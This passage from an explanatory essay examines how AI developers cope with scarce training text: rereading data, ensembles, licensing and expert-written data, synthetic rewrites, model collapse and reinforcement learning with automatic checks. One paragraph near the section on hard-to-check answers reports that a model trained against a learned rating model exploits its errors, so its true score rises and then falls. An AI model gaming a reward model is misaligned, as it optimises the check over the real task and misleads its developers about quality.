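They got below that limit by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions (an ensemble). Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a text contains many clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely mainly on some of them, while models that start from different random settings pick up different ones.

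Kim and colleagues combine all these methods, extrapolate to unlimited compute, and estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83 per cent of the improvement. The extra compute is then needed only for training, whereas the bigger models in the Chinchilla example would need more compute every time somebody used them.

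Others have since added to these savings. Xu and colleagues had models train on each passage a second time with some of the tokens hidden, which makes memorising harder. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *q0* (2026) uses the rules of Slowrun, a public challenge to train the best possible model on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. The method it set out to improve already did as well on 100 million tokens as a set of reference models did on a billion.

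That tenfold saving partly reflects how slowly the reference models improve with more data. Increasing their training data from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers their loss by only about 0.08, so even a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a lot of extra text.

Some alternatives to rereading have done less well. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic data, such as sequences of matching brackets, and then on real text. When they had only 100 million tokens of real text, using all the compute to reread it gave a lower loss than starting with any of the synthetic data.

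These methods resemble the way Americans saved fuel after 1973, because researchers are trying to get more from the input that has become scarce. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 per cent. The methods let developers get as much from one token as they otherwise would from several, so they can get below the limits in the table without a higher σ.

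### The cost in compute and time

The saving of 5.17 times is an estimate for unlimited compute. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied how much compute rereading takes in practice, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With the best settings, a model that read a billion tokens twenty times matched one that read 8 billion different tokens once. It used an eighth of the text and about two and a half times the compute. Under the single-pass formula, no amount of compute could make up for that much missing text, whichever set of constants is used.

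The bigger obstacle may be time. A model processes a batch of passages and adjusts its parameters before starting the next batch. Min found that small batches work best for rereading, probably because they make each adjustment less precise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. But small batches also mean many more adjustments, and none can start until the previous one is finished. Extra chips can speed up a large batch by splitting the work, but they help much less with a long series of small ones.

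Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting the most out of that text would take 214 passes and about 340 million adjustments. Training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. Dividing the model among eight times as many chips would shorten that by a factor of 3.75 at most, to about six years.

Min stresses that this example is only illustrative. Its model is 47 times bigger than any in the experiments and uses more than 3,000 times as much text. The example also assumes that the developer keeps training until almost no improvement is left, but a company would probably stop much earlier, because the first passes help the most. A developer with a deadline can do better with larger batches, even though they use the text less well. Still, replacing text with rereading takes time as well as chips, and delay hurts a developer that has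 competitors.

According to Min, even the rule that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text depends on the batch size. The larger the batch, the more passes remain nearly as good as new text.

The savings may also not hold for large models. Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. The curves Kim and colleagues fitted predict that the savings will persist with more text, but the Chinchilla constants show that a reasonable-looking curve can be badly wrong when extended. The evidence for training on the same text a few times is stronger, because Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on models with billions of parameters.

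### What a company does when its text is fixed

Even if compute can replace text, a company may not find the compute worth paying for. Hao and Merrill consider a company that has no competitors, gets its text for free, and pays for the compute to train and run a model. A better model is useful to more customers, so the company can charge more for each token it produces. To keep the mathematics simple, they set σ to zero, so the model's quality depends on either its size or its text, whichever is more limiting.

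When text is plentiful, cheaper compute leads the company to train bigger models on more text. When text is fixed, the text determines the best size for the model, and extra parameters are wasted. The company's spending on training is then:

spending = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ calculations per dollar

If the amount of text doubles, the best model size roughly doubles too, so spending on training rises fourfold. If chips become twice as efficient, spending halves because the company buys the same training run at half the price. In this economic model, innovation that saves data makes a company buy more compute. For example, a discovery that makes each token as useful as two would double both the best model size and spending on training.

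Hao and Merrill compare these results with estimates from Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold each year, while calculations per dollar grow 1.37-fold. They conclude that if text were already the limit, compute would be growing far faster than is profitable. By their formula, a company with fixed text would cut its training spending by about 27 per cent each year, provided that better methods reduced the need for parameters and data equally.

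Developers are not behaving like this. They may still have enough text, or they may be spending too much. But some of the new compute probably goes into the kinds of replacement that the model rules out, such as rereading the same text, and some into training on problems and feedback rather than collected text.

Hao and Merrill also find that spending is growing too fast even when text is plentiful, at least under their default assumption about demand. But they appear to compare the fivefold annual growth in calculations with a limit of 4.1-fold that applies to spending in dollars. Each dollar buys 1.37 times as many calculations every year, so spending is growing only about 3.65-fold, which is within the limit.

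The result for fixed text depends mostly on setting σ to zero. The Chinchilla formula gives a milder result, assuming that every equal fall in loss is worth the same to customers and ignoring the cost of running the model. If chips become 1 per cent more efficient, the company makes its model about 0.76 per cent bigger, even though it has no more text. When chips become twice as efficient, its spending on training falls by about 15 per cent, instead of by half as it does when σ is zero.

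## Finding and buying more human data

Developers who are short of text can get more out of each token or look for more text. Companies produce more oil when its price goes up, which economists call a rising supply curve. Training text also has a rising supply curve, but with a different shape. A huge amount of web text costs almost nothing to copy, and much of the rest costs thousands of dollars per million tokens.

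### The stock of public text

The usual estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the size of Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. With the uncertainty in each number included, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, but the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

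A lot of web text is junk, so Villalobos and colleagues then assumed that developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models worse. But developers can train on the good part several times, so the researchers multiplied its size by three to five. This left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

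In 2024 the largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the entire stock in about 2028, and Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if companies made models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

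Villalobos and colleagues calculated that after that point, with the stock of data fixed, making models bigger could still bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

Their first forecast, in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out as early as 2024. It was wrong because researchers later learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm. These two findings raised the estimated stock at least tenfold, although nobody had discovered any new text. Oil forecasts have gone wrong similarly when better drilling made it worthwhile to exploit known deposits that had been useless before.

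By late 2026 the forecast period had begun, and people were still quoting the figure of 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly what a trend of 2.4-fold growth per year predicts from Meta's 15 trillion a year earlier. To reach that total, Alibaba extracted text from PDFs and added some synthetic data. The leading American companies keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the shortage of good web text did slow progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it.

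The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

### The case for costlier data

Ferguson and Levin think that only cheap data is running out. They rank data by how hard it is to extract and refine, as one might rank oil fields. Tidy, labelled datasets that anyone can download are the easiest to use. Badly scanned handwriting, unlabelled video and company databases are harder. About 90 per cent of the collections of the Smithsonian and the British National Archives exist only in physical form. The largest category may be information that nobody records, such as the hand movements of surgeons.

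Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, AI earned too little to justify collecting anything but the cheapest data. Ferguson and Levin expect that to change as models learn to do valuable professional work. They write that the "proven reserves" of expensive data are orders of magnitude larger than what developers have used.

"Proven reserves" is too strong a term for what Ferguson and Levin describe, which the oil industry would call a resource. Proven reserves are deposits that companies can almost certainly extract at a profit with current prices and technology. A resource is oil that merely exists, and a lot of it will stay in the ground.

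OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, from a non-profit that promotes access to private data, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data and that more than 180 zettabytes remain. Like the World Economic Forum's 40 zettabytes, this common statistic counts every kind of recording, and much of that wouldn't improve a language model. The estimate is probably true, but it would be true even if developers had used all the text in Google's index, which comes to about 2 million gigabytes, or roughly a hundred-millionth of 180 zettabytes.

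Oderinwale and Kazlauskas repeat the claim and say roughly 99 per cent of data remains "dark". They work for Open Data Labs, a data-market company that stands to gain if people believe unused data is valuable. Their list of data deals is more reliable because it comes from public announcements, company filings and press reports that others can check.

The estimates for text alone are less encouraging. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding all of these to the web would increase the raw stock about sixfold, but would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, because training sets more than double every year. The world's oil use has grown by only a per cent or two a year in recent decades, so reserves six times as large would last for generations.

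### What text costs

News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, will get more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 for each non-fiction book, and half of that goes to the author. Video makers get $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the people who had created the material.

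A legal settlement provides another price. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for copying some 500,000 books from pirate libraries.

Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The table converts these prices into the cost of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. It assumes that a book has 80,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, and that typists earn $10 an hour.

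| Source of text | Per million tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Paid typists | $3,300 | $50 billion |
| Books at the settlement price | $30,000 | $450 billion |
| Books at the HarperCollins price | $50,000 | $750 billion |

The totals for books are hypothetical, because 15 trillion tokens would take 150 million books, and Google estimated in 2010 that only about 130 million different books existed. But they show how steeply the cost of text rises. A barrel of American shale oil costs several times as much to produce as a barrel from the Gulf, while the cost of a single text dataset ranges from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars.

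Villalobos and colleagues doubted that paying people to write general text would ever be economical. The largest AI companies could now afford to spend $50 billion on it, but hurriedly typed text would probably be worse than good web pages. If past trends continued, a company would also need 2.4 times as much of it the following year.

Old books are much cheaper. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million books at a time, with dealers' sales rising fivefold within months. At an assumed $10 a copy, the text costs $100 per million tokens, excluding scanning, which is one five-hundredth of the HarperCollins price. But the supply is limited, and the low price depends on copyright law.

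### Copyright, blocked crawlers and privacy

In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on printed books it had bought and scanned was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The exception did not cover the pirated copies that Anthropic kept, which led to the settlement. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little evidence that its models would hurt the market for their books. That judge warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal. If higher courts agree, text that now costs $100 per million tokens could cost as much as a licence.

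Website owners can also refuse access. Many use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, may not visit. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by a group of volunteer researchers called the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains. It found that within a year, new restrictions had come to cover about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

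These restrictions are only requests, and some crawlers ignore them. They also do little about pages that developers have already copied. But OpenMined points out that heavy crawling has knocked some sites offline. Owners have responded with stronger technical barriers that can also shut out archives and researchers.

A higher oil price leads companies to produce more oil, but when text becomes more valuable, some owners start charging for pages that used to be free. In the News Corp and Reddit deals, developers are paying largely for writing that would exist anyway. The deals may give them more reliable access, but add much less to the supply than you might expect from their price.

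Privacy law restricts access to another large part of the stock. European Union data protection law requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts in 2024 after regulators objected, then went ahead in 2025 without using private messages. Villalobos and colleagues call training on private messages a grave violation of privacy.

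Private data can be useful without becoming training data. A hospital, for example, can let a model look up a patient's records while answering a doctor's question. But this only helps the hospital's own staff and doesn't improve the next general-purpose model.

### Judging data before buying it

An oil refinery can test a sample of crude for density and sulphur, and the seller loses only the sample. Data is harder to sell because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain, a buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and could copy it while doing so. If sellers hide their data to prevent copying, buyers can't tell good datasets from bad ones and won't pay much for either. Owners of good data may then decide not to sell.

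Even a full inspection can't show whether the seller has the right to license everything in the dataset. A dataset's value is also hard to judge, because it depends on what the buyer already has. A medical archive is worth little to a company that has trained on most of the same articles.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare this with the early grain trade, in which buyers and sellers argued about quality until standard grades and contracts made loads comparable. Grain is a hopeful precedent, but loads of the same grade are interchangeable, while a second copy of a dataset is almost useless to someone who has the first. Standard contracts might settle the legal questions, but it is hard to see how a grade could reflect what a dataset would add to each buyer's collection.

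Developers can avoid part of this problem by commissioning new data. They can specify what they want, check the first batch and stop ordering if it is poor.

### Paying experts to show how they work

Commissioned work has become a large business. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that AI developers want it because most professions have no equivalent of the enormous public record programmers have created by sharing code on sites such as GitHub. A textbook can explain geology without showing how a petroleum engineer combines well readings, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next.

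Handshake, an American job site for students, now recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to provide this missing information. The company recreates the files and software they use at work, and they help design tasks and marking criteria for AI models.

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data, where coverage means the range of skills the data shows. More web pages mostly add quantity. Expert work can improve quality and coverage, so even a small amount can be very valuable.

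Mercor, one of Handshake's rivals, has grown fast. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

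A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is higher than what it has earned in any full year so far. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor's actual revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that make large general-purpose models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Handshake's AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion a year in revenue in little more than a year, and pays 60 to 70 per cent of that to experts.

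This is the best evidence for Ferguson and Levin's argument. Developers offered money for data that didn't exist, and companies organised people to produce it within months, far faster than anyone opened new rare earth mines after 2010. But these figures measure revenue, which is price multiplied by quantity, so they show that supply responds to money, not how quickly the cost rises.

Expert work also can't match the volume of web text. In the blog post *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls for data collection on the scale of the largest computing projects and puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year. If all of that money paid people $50 an hour to type 40 words a minute without a break, they would produce about 0.4 trillion tokens, less than 3 per cent of what Llama 3 was trained on.

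Estimates of total spending vary widely. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an account of a conference talk, puts it at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each AI company, without making clear what that includes. willdepue expects the total to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Compute spending is in the hundreds of billions, so $7 billion is far from a reversal, although that figure leaves out work that AI companies do themselves.

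Spending on data could be growing because the shortage is getting worse, but it could also be growing because developers have found a profitable new use for expert work. willdepue suggests that one reason developers might keep paying more is that a dataset that improves a model by 1 per cent may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes the model from doing 99 per cent of a job to doing all of it.

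Developers can't buy human examples of skills that no human has. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can readily supply, and thinks developers are already close to it in many areas. People can still set problems they can't solve themselves, as long as there is a way to check the answers, but a model has to produce the solutions.

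## Training on machine-made data and checked practice

Training material that comes from computers instead of people is AI's closest equivalent to the synthetic rubber of the Second World War. A developer can have a model rewrite existing text, have a strong model write examples for another model, or let a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check.

Processing text doesn't create new facts about the world, so any information that machine-made data adds must come from elsewhere. Rewritten text gets it from the original, examples from a stronger model get it from what that model has learned, and checked practice gets it from the checker's verdict on each answer.

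### Rewriting web pages

Suppose a web page has good advice on repairing bicycles, buried among adverts and spelling mistakes. A developer asks a model to rewrite it as an encyclopaedia article, and perhaps also as a list of questions and answers, then adds the new versions to the training set with the original. The new versions are easier to learn from, though they contain no extra facts about bicycles except any that the model remembers or makes up. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a recipe like this, in which a model rewrites each page several times in the style of Wikipedia and the training set combines the rewrites with the originals.

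*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic data included pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, that a 7-billion-parameter model had rewritten. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone.

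Rewritten text on its own did no better than ordinary web text. This matters for the economics because, if the two were perfect substitutes, no mixture could beat both. Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to find the best mix, testing ten shares from zero to 100 per cent. For rewritten text, the best share settled at around 30 per cent.

Page rewrites by a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those by a model with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model, and its encyclopaedia-style rewrites were worse. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the information comes from the original page.

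The speed-up of five to ten times is probably too high for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text. Developers normally remove the worst pages first, so part of the gain may come from tidying up pages they would have discarded. A high share of synthetic text also worked less well for bigger models in these tests, and leading models are hundreds of times bigger than the largest one tested.

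Even so, developers rewrite text on a huge scale. According to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewritten web pages. The full training mixture had 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If each synthetic token was included once, synthetic text made up about 40 per cent of the mixture. The model did well on tests, but nobody trained a second model without the synthetic text, so the scores can't show how much the rewriting helped.

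Rewriting also makes lower-quality pages worth using, much as a refinery can be adapted to process heavier crude. The chip company NVIDIA used to rewrite only the best pages in its web collection. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five rewriting instructions to pages one grade lower and got 2.1 trillion new tokens.

Translation can supply training text for languages that have little of it online. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a model translate English documents into twelve Indian languages, checked the translations automatically and mixed them with text that people had written. Making this material 10 per cent of the training mixture brought substantial gains, and larger shares added less. The trained model learns to discuss in Hindi subjects that only English pages had covered, but translated pages contain little about the parts of Indian life that writers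 in English never recorded.

### Examples from a stronger model

A developer can also start with only a topic, ask a strong model for a textbook chapter or a set of worked problems, remove the bad ones and train a new model on the rest. The new model needs far fewer tokens because the strong model was already trained on trillions of them. The industry as a whole saves less data than this suggests, since someone had to train the strong model on human text.

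When the teacher model is weak, the results can be poor. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbooks from keywords and outlines. Models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text, and in small runs the best share of textbooks in the training data was often below 5 per cent.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, had better results from basing every factual example on a real text. PleIAs chose 58,698 Wikipedia articles, had a leading model write sample questions, answers and reasoning about them, and used these samples to train two smaller helper models. The helpers then produced about a hundred questions for every passage, with answers drawn from it. With extra exercises such as arithmetic and editing, the collection came to almost 80 billion tokens.

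PleIAs compared this collection with English Wikipedia and a collection of educational PDFs by training identical 600-million-parameter models on each with the same compute. The model trained on the synthetic text scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than the others. It did worse than other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, as one might expect given its narrow set of sources.

The comparison with Wikipedia suggests that the extra points came mostly from the form of the text, because both collections drew on the same encyclopaedia. Reasoning explains only a little of the difference, since removing it and keeping the questions and answers lowered scores on open-ended questions from 24.3 to 22 per cent and hardly changed multiple-choice scores. A model trained entirely on answering questions may simply be good at tests made of questions. To allow for this, PleIAs briefly trained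 the other two models to answer questions, but this was a tiny part of their training. PleIAs also made the dataset it was testing.

Some synthetic data, such as sequences of matching brackets, contains no facts about the world. Stern and colleagues found that models did better by training repeatedly on real text than by spending some of that compute on brackets first. When the brackets got extra compute instead, they helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion. The models also forgot most of what they had learned from the brackets once training on language began. Stern and colleagues suggest mixing synthetic data in gradually, and don't conclude that it is useless.

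The companies with the best models also can't easily find a stronger model to generate their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated its synthetic data, along with specialised internal and outside models. OpenAI used them partly to fill gaps in subjects, languages and formats with little specialised data. An older model can still help a newer one if it writes many answers and the developer keeps only the good ones, but much of the new information then comes from whoever or whatever selects them.

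Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of GPT-6 Astra's training data was synthetic. The European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to publish a summary of that data, but Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers only have to state on the official form whether they used each kind of data, not how much. No one audits the answers. AIAL, a research group that studies AI accountability, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that many companies were vague about synthetic data even though the form has specific questions about it.

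### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors can build up. Suppose one document in a thousand in a collection is about beekeeping. Even a model that imitates the collection perfectly has a 37 per cent chance of writing a thousand new documents with none about beekeeping. If that happens, a second model trained only on those documents will have no examples of beekeeping to learn from, and neither will any model trained on the second one's output. Rare subjects disappear first, and over many generations the text becomes more uniform.

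In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage in the collection, and trained the next model on those continuations. Over several generations, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better) rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

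The paper is famous for this result, but it also reported that performance fell only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original articles.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that throwing away the original data is unrealistic, since developers keep what they have and add to it. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. When the stories each model generated replaced the previous collection, the loss rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. When they replaced the old stories with a collection of new ones that grew just as fast, the loss still rose, though more slowly. So a larger quantity of text could not make up for losing the original stories.

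Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. After n generations, its error has these upper limits, as multiples of the error after one:

replacing the data: n

keeping all of it: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations the first is 10 and the second is 1.55. The second never reaches 1.65, because each new generation is a smaller part of the whole collection and its mistakes have less effect.

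The experiment is less reassuring than the theorem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether models lose the variety of human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the old pictures slowed the decline without stopping it, and the models gradually lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites evidence that a model trained on all the accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. Keeping the original data prevents a runaway decline, but it doesn't ensure that synthetic data is useful.

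Collapse looks avoidable for a large developer. OpenAI's crawled data goes back to about 2013, long before chatbots wrote much of the web. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse from rewritten text, although their textbook mixtures did show the pattern that the theory of collapse predicts, and they tested only one generation. Recent material is a harder problem, because old web pages won't help if models write most of what appears online about events in 2027. Shumailov and colleagues think the companies that collected web data early will keep an advantage over those that start now.

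### Practice with automatic checking

In the previous examples, a model learns by imitating text. In reinforcement learning it tries things and finds out whether they worked.

A programming problem might ask for a function that finds an hour when two people are both free. The developer has 50 pairs of calendars with known answers. The model writes 16 different functions, and a computer runs each of them on all 50 pairs. Three pass every test. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other 13 less likely. After thousands of such problems, the model writes correct functions more often, even though nobody has shown it a solution. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final number with a known answer or verify every step of a formal proof.

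Elon Musk has compared training on synthetic data to writing an essay and then grading it yourself (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). That objection is sound when a model judges its own work, but it doesn't apply here because running the function gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's assessment. Nor does it apply to AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind trained on 100 million artificial geometry examples. A program derived them from the rules of geometry, so they were correct by construction.

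Practice uses a lot of compute for each piece of information. The model may write thousands of tokens in one attempt and get back only a yes or a no. If all 16 functions pass, or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers therefore need a constant supply of problems at the right difficulty, and much of the expert work they buy from companies like Mercor goes into writing them. Practice is still the kind of machine-made data most like synthetic rubber, because it turns a different and more plentiful input, computing power, into something that does the same job. Rewritten text is closer to recycled rubber, since it reuses existing text.

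OpenAI says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clearer test in January 2025. It took a model that had only been pre-trained and gave it problems with automatic checks but no worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

There is some dispute about what models learn this way. Later in 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models that had not yet practised solved as many problems as those that had, and sometimes more. On that evidence, practice made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This is consistent with how the algorithm works, since it can only reinforce successes the model happens to produce. Practice therefore depends on pre-training good enough for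 the model to succeed sometimes. But small gains can accumulate, because the model may now solve once in a hundred attempts a problem it could not solve at all last month.

### Progress since "peak data"

Sutskever's "peak data" talk of December 2024 was one of several such warnings. A month later, Musk said AI had already exhausted the sum of human knowledge. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had called the shortage "a serious bottleneck" and warned that without more data, companies could no longer scale up their models efficiently.

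AI then improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. When Sutskever spoke, the best models could solve less than 2 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Models reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 per cent by the end of that year.

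Models have also gone beyond problems with known answers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses 372 papers of new mathematics that OpenAI had released. He knew of no direct practical uses for the papers, but expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do much more with them.

This record refutes the claim that running short of web text would soon halt AI progress. Sutskever's actual forecast has held up better, because he expected agents and synthetic data to take over, and to a large extent they have. He may still have been too pessimistic about pre-training, which Todd lists as one of four sources of progress that have all kept working. The other three are reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer when they answer, and the software that lets them act as agents.

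Because so much is changing at once, nobody can tell from the test scores which substitute improved the model. GPT-6 Astra's training data included web pages, material from business partners, conversations with users, synthetic data and tasks written by professionals. To measure the effect of any one of these, the company would have to train the model again without it, and no leading developer has published such a test on its largest models. Even such tests would not cleanly separate each contribution. If reinforcement learning works only on a well pre-trained model, removing either the reinforcement learning or the good pre-training could eliminate most of the gain, and the two measured effects would add up to more than the total.

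FrontierMath is also the most favourable kind of test for checked practice. High scores on it are good evidence that AI can overcome a shortage of text in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in law or medicine.

### Where answers are hard to check

DeepSeek's 2025 report allows a rough comparison between quick and slow checking. R1, its finished reasoning model, scored 80 per cent on the AIME, about twice the score of V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which had the same pre-training. On a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49 per cent and V3 scored 42. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing changes to a large program took so long. Models have since become very good at long software projects, so better engineering and more chips seem able to reduce the delay when a computer does the checking.

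Chips help much less when an answer has to be checked in the physical world. A computer can test a short function in a second, while a trial of a new drug may take five years and give one result. A developer could have the model practise on a simulation of the human body, but the model would also learn any mistakes in the simulation.

In other fields, experts disagree about what makes a good answer. In 2024 OpenAI asked people to compare o1-preview, its first reasoning model, with the older GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

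Developers can score an essay by training a second model to predict how people would rate it. The new information then comes from the people who supplied the ratings, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. OpenAI researchers measured this in 2022, using simulated raters so that they could always look up the true score. As they trained a model further to raise its predicted score, its true score first rose and then fell.

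Asking the model to judge itself takes fewer resources but is less reliable. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review of research on self-improving AI, reports that when models criticise and revise their own text, the improvement usually stops within a few rounds. Models often fail to fix a mistake even when given its location. Automatic filters for training data make similar errors. NVIDIA had already started training Nemotron 3 Nano when it noticed that its quality filter was rating translated adverts and small talk highly.

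The evidence on these harder fields is thin, and some of it is old by the standards of AI, but it is consistent with what developers spend money on. OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra, which it would have little need to do if its models could generate and check such examples themselves. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also think synthetic data can't fully replace varied real-world data when a model has to handle unusual cases or new subjects, although they offer no measurements.

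## Why training data does not behave like oil

Developers can use less text and find substitutes for it, much as Americans did with fuel. But training on a web page doesn't use it up the way burning petrol does, so a hundred companies can train on the same page. This changes what data is worth and how quickly a shortage would hurt.

### Using data without using it up

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Oil, factories and office desks are all rival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the observation that data is nonrival, because any number of firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once. In the 2019 version of the paper, they imagine machines with this property, so that every car worker in the country could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

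In their model, a firm's output depends on its data and its workers:

output = data^η × labour

Here η is the percentage by which output rises when the firm has 1 per cent more data. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06. Suppose a country's population doubles, and so does its number of firms. If its oil supply doubles too, each firm has as much oil as before and output per person stays the same. If its data doubles and the firms share it, each firm has twice as much data as before. Output per person then rises by about 4.5 per cent, partly because higher output generates still more data. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. (The model also includes a gain from having more kinds of product, which this figure leaves out.)

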